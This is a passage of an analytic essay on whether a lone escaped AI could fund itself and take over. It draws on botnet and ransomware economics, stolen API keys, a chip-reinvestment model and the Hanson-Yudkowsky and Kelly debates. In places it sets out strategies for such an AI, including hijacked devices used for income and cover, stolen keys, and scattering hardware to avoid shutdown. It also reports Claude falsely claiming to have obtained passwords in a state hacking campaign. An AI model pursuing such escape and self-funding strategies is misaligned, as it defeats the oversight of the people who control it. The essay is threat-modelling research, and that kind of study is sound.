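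None of these experiments or incidents tests that kind of loyalty. The closest evidence comes from people who became attached to an AI without being asked to do anything dangerous for it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. Some described it as a friend or partner. Users campaigned under the slogan "Keep4o", but OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

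The users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o running sought the same outcome that an AI trying to avoid shutdown would need, and the company kept the model available for about six more months. There is no good evidence that GPT-4o organised them. Their campaign was open and legal, and they risked little more than ridicule.

Lemoine risked more by going public on behalf of LaMDA against his employer's wishes, and Google dismissed him. If LaMDA had really been planning an escape, an engineer with access to Google's systems would have been a very useful ally, but he lost that access by speaking up for it. To be useful, he would have had to keep quiet, keep his job, and break the rules when the AI asked him to.

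## What botnets and criminal businesses show about starting with nothing

Cybercriminals already do much of what an AI in a lone seed scenario would have to do. They take over strangers' machines, get money from victims they never meet, and hire people who know them only by a nickname. They work almost entirely through an internet connection, and they can't sign contracts in their own names or take a dishonest partner to court. They are a closer match than conquerors, who needed armies, or ordinary founders, who can identify themselves to a bank.

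Tests of AI agents have mostly lasted hours or days, often against targets researchers had prepared. Criminal groups have operated for years while police and security companies tried to stop them, and leaks and court cases have made some of their finances public.

### Gathering machines

Some people with ordinary skills have built very large botnets. Three Spaniards who ran one called Mariposa controlled computers at more than 12 million internet addresses before police arrested them in 2010. They had bought the software from a Slovenian programmer. Investigators said the men had limited computer skills and lived modestly.

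Three young Americans, one of them a student at Rutgers University, wrote Mirai in 2016, partly to attack rivals in the small business of hosting Minecraft games. It infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and about 600,000 at its peak that November, according to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*. Three months later it had shrunk to about 100,000. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) concludes that novice methods were enough to threaten some of the best-defended targets on the internet. But the known income from Mirai was modest. Its three creators admitted to earning bitcoins then worth about $180,000 by using infected devices to fake clicks on advertisements.

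The Conficker botnet, which appeared in 2008, grew to several million computers but earned its makers little for its size. They briefly used it to sell fake antivirus software and then seem to have abandoned it. Using it had become risky, because companies and researchers had formed a group to block it and Microsoft had offered a $250,000 reward for help catching its makers.

911 S5 was a better business. The US Justice Department alleges that YunHe Wang infected millions of home computers and charged criminals to use their internet addresses, so that a fraudster on another continent could look like an ordinary household. The network covered more than 19 million addresses, and Associated Press (2024) reports that Wang made at least $99 million from it. That is about $5 per address. One computer may use several addresses over time, so he probably earned more than that per machine.

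Botnets of this size still exist. In 2025, Google sued the unknown operators of BADBOX 2.0, which had infected more than 10 million cheap Android devices, such as television boxes. That year, the internet company Cloudflare estimated that another botnet, Aisuru, had one to four million infected devices.

### What an infected device is worth

In *Botcoin*, Huang, Dharmdasani and colleagues studied criminals who used infected computers to mine bitcoin. They explain that an infected computer gives whoever controls it a unique internet address and some computing power. The address is useful for sending spam, faking clicks or hiding where an attack comes from. An AI would need the computing power to run on the machine, but that power has usually been worth very little.

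ZeroAccess, a botnet of 1.9 million computers, used both. In 2013, CoinDesk (2013) passed on an estimate by the security company Symantec that mining earned the operators about 41 cents per computer per year. For the whole botnet that comes to

1,900,000 × $0.41 ÷ 365 ≈ $2,100 a day.

Symantec also measured the extra electricity and estimated that it cost each victim 29 cents a day. The operators needed more than eight months of mining to earn that much from each computer. Nearly two million computers supplied less than 0.3 per cent of the bitcoin network's computing power, because other miners had better equipment. Wyke (2013), a security researcher, estimated that the same botnet made $90,000 to $200,000 a day from fake clicks. The operators eventually stopped the mining.

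*Using Stolen Computer Processing Cycles to Mine Bitcoin* (Patringenaru, 2014) reports that the ten mining operations whose income Huang and colleagues could estimate earned at least 4,500 bitcoins over two years. The researchers still thought mining was unlikely to pay for building a botnet, but it could bring in extra money for somebody who already had one. The business later became attractive again because ordinary processors can mine newer cryptocurrencies.

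Mirai's devices, which Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* lists as home routers, air-quality monitors and surveillance cameras, would have been useless for running a large language model. Even if each had 128 megabytes of memory to spare, which is generous for a cheap camera of that time, one copy of Mistral Large 4, at 1.05 terabytes, would need about 8,200 of them. If each device took 30 milliseconds to pass its results to the next, producing one token would take about four minutes, compared with two seconds on home computers. All 600,000 devices together could hold 73 copies.

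In Gwern's story, the AI Clippy hijacks a billion devices and runs its own computation on them. Criminal experience suggests that an AI would do better to use hijacked devices for income and disguise, as the ZeroAccess and 911 S5 botnets did, and spend the money on proper servers.

### Stealing the use of an AI

Criminals now also steal access to AI models that run on somebody else's servers. They need only an API key, a kind of password that lets a program use a company's models at the key owner's expense.

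In March 2026, a thief stole a key from METR, the nonprofit that helped to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. The thief used it for three weeks and consumed credits worth about $600,000 before METR noticed (METR, 2026). That is about $28,600 a day, enough to run some 215 agents at the price of Bottleneck Labs' agents. METR often runs very large tests, so heavy use didn't look strange, and the developer had given METR the credits for free, so no bill arrived. If an organisation that studies rogue deployments could miss this much unauthorised use, less specialised ones probably could too.

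In May, other attackers probed METR's systems and tried to trick its staff. They relied heavily on AI agents to look for weaknesses. METR had received a warning that they seemed to want money and perhaps access to the most advanced models. It found no sign that they obtained any private data. Anthropic (2026) describes a political hacker who used stolen keys in a campaign against several victims.

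A stolen API key would solve a lone AI's problem of weak hardware. The AI could run hundreds of capable agents in a first-rate data centre without moving any weights or paying rent. But it could use only the models the developer offers, and the developer can see the requests and cancel the key. METR's thief could use only public models, and lost access once METR recognised what was happening. An AI that relied on stolen keys would need a steady supply of them, and a good share of the owners would have to be as slow to notice as METR was.

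### Turning machines into money

In 2008, an IBM employee claimed that Storm, a botnet that sent spam, was earning "millions and millions of dollars every day". Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) checked this in *Spamalytics* by joining the botnet. They changed the links in a small part of its spam to lead to a harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy, then counted how many people tried to buy something.

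Almost 350 million emails in 26 days led to 28 attempted purchases, worth $2,731.88. The researchers handled about 1.5 per cent of the network, so they estimated that the whole campaign brought in about $7,000 a day, or $9,500 on days when it was active. The higher rate would come to $3.5 million a year, and about half of that would probably go to the company behind the pharmacy. Kanich and colleagues warn against applying their figures to other campaigns. With so few purchases, the number could have been 20 or 40 by chance.

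Sending spam through somebody else's botnet cost a little under $80 per million messages, so the 350 million messages would have cost about $28,000 to send and earned only $2,731.88. The spam made sense only for people who already owned the botnet. The researchers guessed that developing and maintaining the botnet's software cost about as much as two or three good programmers. An AI with no money could do that work itself, so Kruel's regress would stop there, as long as the AI had somewhere to run while it worked.

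A later study, *Show Me the Money* by Kanich, Weaver and colleagues, covered the shops instead of the botnet. The researchers noticed that many shops numbered their orders in sequence. If they placed one order numbered 5,000 and another a day later numbered 5,400, the shop had received about 400 orders in between. Seven pharmacies together received more than 82,000 orders a month, and three sellers of counterfeit software together received more than 37,000. Multiplying orders by typical prices, the researchers estimated monthly sales at $2.4 million for the largest business, $200,000 for the smallest and about $9.8 million for all ten.

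These are sales before costs, and some orders would have failed. Leaked accounts show that one pharmacy, Rx-Promotion, took in $609,000 in 27 days. After refunds, card fees and commission for the people who sent the spam, about $270,000 remained for the pills, the staff and any profit.

The pharmacies also needed banks. *Click Trajectories* (2011), a study based on over 100 purchases, found that a handful of banks handled the payments for 95 per cent of the spam-advertised medicines, replicas and software. A spammer with a million captured computers could therefore lose his income if a few banks stopped cooperating. Cryptocurrency has since given criminals another way to get paid.

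### A criminal company with a payroll

Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Conti, a Russian-speaking gang, was among the most successful ransomware groups until February 2022, when a Ukrainian researcher leaked its internal chats. *Money Over Morals* (2023) reconstructs Conti's business from 168,000 of the messages and the payment addresses in them.

Conti's chats contain 463 nicknames. One manager listed 81 people in his part of the gang, who cost $146,294 a month, or about $1,800 each. The journalist Brian Krebs reports on Krebs on Security (2022) that staff worked five-day weeks in staggered shifts and were paid on the 1st and 15th of each month. Some didn't know whom they were working for. Conti advertised for programmers and testers on ordinary job sites, and recruits wondered why they were paid in cryptocurrency and couldn't learn their employer's name. Managers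 gave them vague or false answers, and Conti apparently had no front company.

Conti is good evidence that people will work for a boss they have never met and an employer they can't identify. According to *Money Over Morals*, the gang's most important members were probably the managers who paid wages, approved expenses and oversaw everyone's work. An AI could plausibly do much of that by text. But it might not save money by replacing the programmers with agents. At $133 a day, an agent costs about $4,000 a month, more than twice Conti's average wage, though it can work around the clock.

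The researchers traced $77.9 million in probable income and $31.2 million in expenses. The traced income is almost certainly incomplete. Partners carried out many of the attacks, and when a payment was split, Conti most often kept 20 per cent. If it had kept only that share of all the traced income, it would have had $15.6 million, half its traced expenses. Krebs on Security reports that the cryptocurrency analysis company Chainalysis estimated that Conti took at least $180 million in 2021 alone. Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group* (2022) counts at least 700 victims.

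Conti did not begin with nothing, either. It grew out of an earlier ransomware gang called Ryuk, whose ransom income probably helped to pay for it. Some of its members had links to another group, Dyre, which police had broken up in 2015. When Conti appeared in 2020, its founders already had years of experience and trusted contacts.

By Chainalysis's estimates at the time, ransomware victims paid a total of about $1.25 billion in 2023 and $814 million in 2024. The 2024 total would support a great many AI agents, but Clippy, the AI in Gwern's story, spends $50 million an hour and would use it up in about 16 hours.

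One theft exceeded that entire year of ransom payments. In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea. North Korea selects its hackers, trains them for years, pays them and protects them from arrest. The theft shows how much money a skilled team can steal over a network, but it is poor evidence of what someone starting alone could do.

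### How the groups ended

| Group | What stopped it | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| Emotet, a botnet | Police from eight countries took over its servers in January 2021 | The botnet, by that November |
| REvil, a ransomware gang | Russia arrested 14 people in early 2022 | Nothing lasting |
| Conti | The leak, which followed its public support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine | Its members, in other gangs |
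| LockBit, a ransomware gang | Police from ten countries seized its websites in February 2024 | New websites within a week, but fewer partners |
| 911 S5 | The arrest of its alleged operator in May 2024 | Nothing, after police closed a relaunched version |
| Mirai | Its three authors pleaded guilty in 2017 | Botnets that other people built from its published code |

Criminal groups tended to return when police seized their equipment but their members stayed free. Someone who knows how to set up servers can easily replace them. An AI might recover even more easily, since any surviving copy could rebuild the rest. To stop it, people might have to find every copy.

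Money left a trail that equipment did not. Conti's payees often cashed out through large exchanges that check their customers' identities, and *Money Over Morals* traced over 90 per cent of the identified ransom payments to two sources. In the 911 S5 case, officers seized about $30 million in assets and identified another $30 million they could seize, according to Schneier on Security's *The Justice Department Took Down the 911 S5 Botnet* (2024). The $60 million total is about three-fifths of the alleged profits. Prosecutors brought charges that carry up to 65 years in prison, and the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Wang, alleged associates and three Thai businesses, according to The Record's *Botnet down and administrator arrested in 911 S5 case, FBI says*.

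An AI that paid for servers in cryptocurrency would need to launder less money than human criminals do, since it wouldn't want houses or cars. But every server it rented would still link its money to a machine that somebody could switch off.

Internal quarrels damaged criminal groups as much as police did. A disgruntled partner published Conti's training material in 2021, six months before the larger leak. Copies of one AI might trust each other more than criminals do, but any human who knew the secret could still reveal it.

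### How much carries over to an AI

This record makes the self-support claim considerably more believable. Mariposa's operators had limited skills, and a few good programmers could keep Storm going. If people of ordinary talent can support themselves for years with stolen machines and money, an AI that programs as well as they do doesn't need to be superintelligent to pay for a few servers.

But the criminals had help. They started with their own computers, homes, bank accounts and friends who could vouch for them, and they could collect cash or sign for a parcel in person. If a scheme failed, they could live with their parents and try again, whereas an AI whose only server goes offline may not get another attempt. Many of the most successful gangs also worked from Russia, which doesn't extradite its citizens and has often left ransomware gangs alone if they attacked foreigners. An AI could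 rent machines there, but it would have no such understanding with the government.

We also don't know how many people tried and failed. Kanich and colleagues mention two researchers, Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio, who argue, without measurements of their own, that several kinds of cybercrime are generally unprofitable. If 1,000 groups start and five become rich, newspapers will report on the five, but a beginner's chances will still be one in 200. The record probably misses some successes too, such as a criminal who made ten million dollars and quietly stopped, because it comes largely from arrests, leaks and infiltrated botnets. So the known cases show that it is possible to start small and get rich, but we can't tell from them how often it works.

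None of these groups took over a country. Conti came closest to trying in April and May 2022, when it attacked Costa Rica's ministries and threatened to overthrow the government. The president declared a national emergency and stayed in office, and Conti shut down its brand within weeks. Analysts suspected the threat was mainly a publicity stunt by a gang that had already decided to close.

Defenders of the takeover scenario can reply that criminals stop once they are rich because they want to enjoy their money. The operators of GandCrab, another ransomware gang, announced in 2019 that they were retiring rich. An AI that wanted power would have no reason to retire, so the fact that no criminal group has taken power is only weak evidence that an AI would fail. But more ambition would not have solved the problems that Conti and 911 S5 ran into, because governments searched harder for a group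 the more it stole. An AI that kept growing after a sensible criminal would have stopped would attract even more attention.

AI is already changing how many people such an operation needs. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. It estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that AI had closed the gap in labour and tools between individual hackers and state teams. In the 2025 campaign, however, people chose the targets, provided the accounts and approved the important steps. Claude also sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. A lone AI would have to make those choices and catch those mistakes itself.

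## Whether small holdings can grow into large ones

None of the criminal groups that got rich online grew to rival a state. An AI that never retired might go further by spending all its profit on more machines, since the income from each machine could help buy the next. How fast it grew would depend on how much each machine earned relative to its cost.

### A model of reinvestment

This model is only illustrative, and its figures are invented. Suppose a chip costs p to buy, earns v a month and costs c a month to run. If the AI spends all its profit on more chips, its holdings grow each month by

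g = (v − c) ÷ p.

If a chip costs $30,000 and earns $1,000 a month after expenses, reinvesting that profit increases holdings by 3.3 per cent a month.

| Profit per chip per month | Monthly growth | Time to double | Time from 10 chips to 10,000 | The same, if the AI loses a tenth of its chips each month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 3.3% | 21 months | 17.5 years | Never (holdings shrink by 7% a month) |
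| $3,000 | 10% | 7 months | 6 years | Never (holdings shrink by 1% a month) |
| $10,000 | 33% | 2.4 months | 2 years | 3 years 2 months |

The agents tested on earning money didn't reliably cover their running costs, which would put g at zero or below. The bottom row is very optimistic, because a chip that clears $10,000 a month pays for itself in three months. Competitors would rush in, so profits this high would last only while the AI could do something nobody else could.

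An AI that rents chips doesn't have to save up to buy them, so it can grow as fast as it finds customers. Suppose a chip costs $1,000 a month to rent, payable in advance, and brings in $2,000 a month. The AI can then double its chips every month, going from ten to 10,000 in about ten months. But if its income falls below the rent, it loses the chips and has nothing to sell.

### Losing machines

If there is a 10 per cent chance each month that somebody shuts the whole operation down, the chance of surviving 24 months is 0.9²⁴, or about 8 per cent. An AI on the fast path would probably fail before it reached 10,000 chips, and one on the 17.5-year path would have practically no chance.

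If the AI instead scatters its chips and loses a tenth of them each month, the fast growth rate falls from 33 to 20 per cent (1.333 × 0.9 = 1.2). After two years it has about 800 chips.

Scattering fairly dependably yields about 800 chips, which is also the average outcome of an 8 per cent chance at 10,000. An AI that mainly wants to survive should therefore scatter, while one that expects a stronger rival within two years might prefer to gamble, much as Clippy does when it gives up stealth for speed. If 20 runaway AIs took the same gamble independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 81 per cent.

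Spreading out also has drawbacks. A copy of Mistral Large 4 needs about 22 closely linked chips, allowing for spare memory, so an AI with ten chips would have to run a smaller model, which would probably earn less. With 10,000 chips, it could run 454 copies, each at a separate site, but every site would need its own lease and payment account, and perhaps someone to do repairs.

### Full markets, visibility and rivals

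In the model, the AI earns as much from its ten-thousandth chip as from its tenth. At $10,000 a month each, 10,000 chips would clear $1.2 billion a year, more than ransomware victims paid in 2024. Few kinds of online work could absorb that much extra supply without prices falling.

Suppose the AI's market can yield no more than $10 million a month, however many chips it uses. The AI reaches that limit with 1,000 chips after 16 months. From then on it can buy at most 333 chips a month, even if the extra chips cost nothing to run, so the next 9,000 take 27 months instead of eight. It could move into other markets, as Tegmark's Prometheus moved from piecework to films, but each new business needs customers, suppliers and often people to act for the AI.

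A larger operation is also easier to notice. At 10 kilowatts for every eight chips, 10,000 chips need 12.5 megawatts. An electricity company will notice that much demand at one address, though it may have no reason to suspect an AI. Once people do suspect something, losses can rise sharply. The Mirai botnet shrank from 600,000 devices to 100,000 in three months, a loss of about 45 per cent a month. An AI losing machines at that rate would have to expand its remaining holdings by more than 80 per cent a month to stay the same size.

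Everyone else's holdings are growing too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, an AI that cleared $3,000 per chip would barely keep its share of the stock. One that cleared $1,000 would lose more than half its share each year, even though its holdings grew by 48 per cent.

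Ten thousand chips at $30,000 each cost $300 million. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending that year, about 2,400 times as much. On the fast path, the AI could match their yearly spending 27 months after reaching 10,000 chips, but it would then own 24 million chips and need $2.9 trillion a year in profit from them. The formula allows this because it doesn't account for customer demand.

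The AI's rivals would also be using AI. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforce of each leading American AI company will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, and that nearly all of these workers will be software. These companies can spend investors' money before they earn any. A lone AI would need a convincing front company to do the same.

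### Hanson's doubts about one small project

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) republishes blog posts from late 2008 in which the two argued about whether one small project could outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools are unusually good at improving one another. UberTool keeps its main improvements to itself and uses them to make still better tools, until its costs are low enough that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

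The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who understood by 1962 that people could use computers to make better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed an audience the mouse, video conferencing and linked text. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better if he had travelled forward in time and seen modern software. Most tools need thousands of small insights to be effective, and these insights usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

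*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson's later version of the argument. A tiny project could take over within months only if its AI became better at theft or innovation than everyone else put together, while everyone else used their own AIs to keep innovating and guarding their property. Hanson thought this resembled a "super-villain comic book plot". He gave fifteen reasons for doubt, including that the overall design of AI systems had mattered only modestly in 60 years of research, and that a few geniuses don't produce most research progress. Muehlhauser agreed with a reader that Hanson's sources supported his claims less strongly than his confident wording suggested.

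*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes Hanson as writing that the world economy, which now doubles about every fifteen years, may start doubling every few months at some point in the next few centuries. But he expects large parts of the economy to speed up together. In that case, a lone AI could get rich more easily, but it would still be just as hard for it to outgrow the rest of the economy.

### Yudkowsky's reply about better minds

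Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's project lacked "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output feeds into its further work. He thought this helped explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not. He thought an AI that used its intelligence to improve its own thinking would be more like human brains than like Engelbart's team.

In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky argued that knowledge crosses borders, which keeps the country with the most knowledge from pulling further and further ahead. China's economy was growing by about 8 per cent a year and Australia's by 3, because China could cheaply import what other countries had already worked out. But the genes behind our ancestors' better brains never reached chimpanzees, so the gap between the two kept widening.

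On this view, an AI could outgrow the rest of the world if its improvements didn't spread to others. Yudkowsky thought improvements were more likely to stay within one AI if there were few leading projects, they published little, and their designs were too different for them to exchange parts. Large gains near the end could then turn a seven-day lead into one that nobody could close. He also pointed out in the 2008 debate that an AI that took over the internet's poorly defended computers could defend them against other AIs. He granted that open-source chess programs had improved faster because their makers shared ideas, and this moved him some way towards Hanson's view, but he still expected one AI to pull ahead.

 

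The maker of a commercial model has every improvement that an escaped copy has, and it also has the staff to train a successor. Published research and weights would help the copy keep up, as imported knowledge helped China, but they would help its rivals just as much. To pull ahead, the copy would need to make a discovery that it could keep secret and use quickly.

Humanity could still lose even if Hanson is right about growth. Yudkowsky noted that AIs might share improvements with each other while people fell behind, because human brains can't download a better algorithm.

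### Does AI research by AI feed on itself?

By 2026, AI companies were using AI for much of their research, so economists could begin to put numbers on this dispute. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether there is a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if nobody adds researchers or computing power. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

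return to research × extra research effort per index point × index points per unit of software progress > 1.

They set the first at 1, because AI software efficiency and research resources have both roughly tripled each year. They put the third at about 6.5, meaning that software 2.7 times as efficient scores about 6.5 points higher. The second therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

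Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers judged that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since early 2025, when its benefit was doubtful, which implies a gain of about 9 per cent a point (the sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09). This is below the threshold, even though the engineers' estimate is very likely too high.

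The result is sensitive to its inputs. The paper also lists an estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research resources still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, and 9 per cent would be enough. But OpenAI reported a 100-fold rise over six months in the share of its research computing used to run coding AIs. If resources are growing faster than the calculation assumes, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher. In a METR (2026) note, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

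All of this concerns companies with enormous computing power. By one estimate in the paper, 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and other work outside the final training runs. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Ten chips that each earned $1,000 a month after costs would bring in $330 a day, about half of what that researcher spends.

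Better software may also help small operations less than large ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding that one part of training became about 2.5 times as efficient each year at the largest scale, but only 1.5 times at small scale. Over five years, that would be a 98-fold gain at the largest scale and an eightfold gain at small scale. The difference may partly be because researchers looked for methods that suited large scale, since their employers kept buying more chips. An AI with few chips would look for methods that worked with the chips it had.

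A test by METR gives some idea of what AI can do on a small research budget. It used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which 82 successive improvements had produced a 33-fold speed-up. The Decoder reports that METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly refined version, and that they made only small contributions. People needed roughly $2,500 worth of work for each further 1 per cent improvement, so $10,000 of their work would have bought about 4 per cent. The contest's long series of small improvements looks much more like Hanson's account of innovation than like a single flash of insight.

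Hanson's picture also allows for runaway progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds, in a mathematical model, that AI research as a whole can become self-amplifying when organisations share improvements, even if no single organisation's research would be. A lone AI that kept its discoveries secret could still use what others published, but it would have to beat their combined efforts to gain on them.

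### Scale or invention

To take over by scale, an AI would have to keep growing faster than companies that started thousands of times larger, in one market after another, without being exposed. It could avoid this with an invention that made scale unnecessary, such as the molecular machines in Yudkowsky's plan. It would then need to keep its 10,000 chips, or perhaps its first ten, running only until the invention was ready.

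## Whether intelligence can replace experiments

How long an AI has to stay hidden while it prepares an invention depends on whether the work requires experiments. If the AI can develop the invention by reasoning alone, it might need only a few rented chips and a few weeks, but experiments would also require a laboratory, supplies, people to do the work, and perhaps years in which nobody asks what the laboratory is for.

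### Kelly's case against thinkism

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, used the word "thinkism" for the view that intelligence can replace experiments. He introduced it in *Thinkism*, a late 2008 post on his blog, The Technium. He was responding to the Singularity Institute's story of a new AI that gets working nanotechnology within days. The institute had said that even humans could probably solve the problems involved if they had hundreds of years to think. Kelly thought this confused intelligence with work.

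He argued that somebody has to watch cells age to find out how they do it. The scientific literature doesn't contain enough data to settle the question, so an AI that had read all of it and reasoned perfectly still wouldn't know the answer. Most of the missing experiments would take days, months or years, because processes in living cells take time. Similarly, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations wouldn't remove the delay, because somebody has to check them against the real process at the speed it happens.

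Kelly accepted that an AI could become smarter than people and make science much faster. He denied only that great discoveries would follow within a year. His argument therefore counts against a takeover in a week, but not against one that takes twenty years.

In a second post, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, Kelly widened the claim. He suggested that clever people overrate intelligence because they credit it with their own success, and that in science imaginative and persistent people often do better than the cleverest. He expected humans to supply the imagination and persistence. This argument is less convincing than his point about missing data, which applies to any thinker. An AI agent that can try something ten thousand times without getting bored is persistent enough, and Kelly gives no reason why an AI couldn't be imaginative.

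### How much a bottleneck matters

We can make the bottleneck exact. Suppose experiments take up a share *e* of a project's time and thinking takes up the rest. If an AI thinks *s* times as fast as people but its experiments take as long as theirs, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (e + (1 − e) ÷ s).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made a similar argument about parallel computers in 1967. If experiments take 40 per cent of the time, thinking ten times as fast makes the project 2.2 times as fast, and instant thinking makes it 2.5 times as fast. Even with instant thinking, a project that would take people 30 years would take 12.

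The AI may also be able to shorten the experiments by designing them better. If it cuts their duration to a quarter, they take 10 per cent of the project's original time instead of 40 per cent, and with instant thinking the whole project goes ten times as fast. The table assumes instant thinking throughout.

| Share of time spent on experiments | Experiments take as long as before | Experiments take a quarter as long | Experiments take a hundredth as long |
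|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 times as fast | 40 times | 1,000 times |
| 40% | 2.5 times | 10 times | 250 times |
| 80% | 1.25 times | 5 times | 125 times |

In the 40 per cent case, an AI that thinks a million times as fast as a person would finish the project hardly any sooner than one that thinks a thousand times as fast. To fit the 30-year project into the single week of Yudkowsky's mail-order plan, the AI would have to shorten the experiments more than 600-fold. Kelly and Yudkowsky therefore disagree mostly about how much experiments can be shortened.

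The formula treats *e* as fixed, which slightly understates how much an AI could speed up a project, because people settled on the present mix of thought and experiment when thought was slow and expensive. A chemist may run a one-day test to avoid a month of calculation, but an AI that could do the calculation in a second would skip the test. But an AI that has to hide may need more time for each experiment than a university would. If secrecy doubled the length of the experiments in the 40 per cent case, even instant thinking would make the project only 1.25 times as fast.

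### How long new technologies have taken

*Contra EY*, a 2022 LessWrong reply to *AGI Ruin*, tries to estimate the delay. Some projects have moved very fast. Lockheed designed and built a jet fighter in 143 days, and Moderna made the first batch of its COVID vaccine 45 days after scientists had sequenced the virus. But these teams could draw on decades of earlier work, and progress was much slower where there was little to draw on. The post counts 27 years from the Wright brothers' first efforts to the mass-produced aeroplane, 36 years from the first synthetic mRNA to a mass-produced mRNA vaccine, and 63 years from an early submarine to one that could sink a warship.

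The post concludes that an AI would need at least 30 years before it could do without human labor. The AI could eventually destroy humanity, but it would first have to spend decades persuading people to let it run their supply chains and carry out complicated experiments.

These intervals include long periods when hardly anyone was trying. One reader made this point about submarines, and it also applies to the atomic bomb. The post counts 40 years from Einstein's theory of relativity to Hiroshima, but researchers discovered nuclear fission only in December 1938, and the first bomb exploded six and a half years later. That shorter interval is a better guide to how fast a determined effort can go, though it is less useful for judging what an AI with no resources could do, because the Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people.

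The critic who compared AIs unfavourably with Napoleon raised similar doubts about weapons. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from first designs to mass production. New weapons require special factories, special materials and skills that people learn only by doing the work. An AI relying on a surprise attack would also have good reason to test its weapon beforehand. Fighter programmes are a harsh comparison, though, because governments keep changing the requirements. Most takeover stories involve something small that copies itself, which would need a much smaller factory but might be harder to get right.

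The same critic noted that scientists publish over a hundred times as many papers a year as they did seventy years ago, yet progress has not obviously sped up. *Contra EY* cites a finding by economists that chip makers need 18 times the research effort of 1971 to keep improving chips at the same rate. If so many extra human researchers have added so little, a data centre full of artificial ones might also add less than one would expect from their number. A commenter replied that AIs would also exchange ideas faster, so a community of them might gain in days the insights that now take years. This seems right for insights that come from discussion, but not for those that depend on new laboratory results.

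### How much a mind can learn from little data

Yudkowsky had published a story about this some months before Kelly's first essay. In *That Alien Message* (2008), the stars begin to flicker, sending one bit of information a second to an Earth where people as clever as Einstein are common. A picture of about four million bits arrives over a month and a half, and further pictures follow ten years apart. By the third, human physicists have worked out much of how objects move in another universe. The senders turn out to be slow and not very bright. People persuade them to connect Earth to their internet, then use the mail-order trick on them. The process takes half a billion years for the humans and three days for the senders.

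Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his data. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. It might still prefer Newton's simpler theory, but Einstein's would be "under direct consideration".

Information theory allows for something like this. One bit can at best eliminate half of the remaining possibilities, so 20 bits can be enough to pick out one theory from a million equally likely ones (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). A single frame of video holds millions of bits, but a bit helps only if it is relevant to the question. For example, the millions of bits a camera records with its lens cap on reveal almost nothing about the room.

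titotal, who challenged Soares's list and works as a computational physicist, argued in 2023 that video of falling apples has the same weakness. According to Newton, all masses attract each other, but two apples that fall side by side don't visibly move together. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other so weakly that each would move little more than a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal's own figure is about ten times smaller because of a slip in the arithmetic, which doesn't affect the argument.) If one pixel covers a fifth of a millimetre, the movement is about 150,000 times too small to shift the image by a pixel. A light breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder.

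To measure this attraction in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish needed heavy lead balls, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. The evidence for general relativity over Newton's theory is even harder to get. Mercury's orbit turns by about a hundredth of a degree more per century than Newton's theory predicts, and the sun bends passing starlight by about a two-thousandth of a degree. A video of an apple shows none of these effects. titotal also showed readers pictures of an apple and some grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics, made by software that contained neither theory. An AI that deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world the pictures came from.

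titotal was testing a stronger claim than the one Yudkowsky made, since a superintelligence could list general relativity among many other theories without having any evidence for it. One of titotal's own alternatives even helps Yudkowsky. The apples might fall because the camera is on an accelerating spaceship, and Einstein got to general relativity partly by asking why someone in an accelerating box can't tell the acceleration from gravity. But an AI that wants to build something has to know which item on its list is true. Einstein's theory was on the list in 1915, and astronomers still had to photograph an eclipse.

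The story also relies on experiments. Once the humans are online, they read the senders' physics papers and learn far more from them than the senders had, but someone in the other universe had to do the laboratory work behind those papers. So a superior mind would still need some experiments, even if Yudkowsky is right about how much it could learn from each one.

### Ways to shrink the experiments

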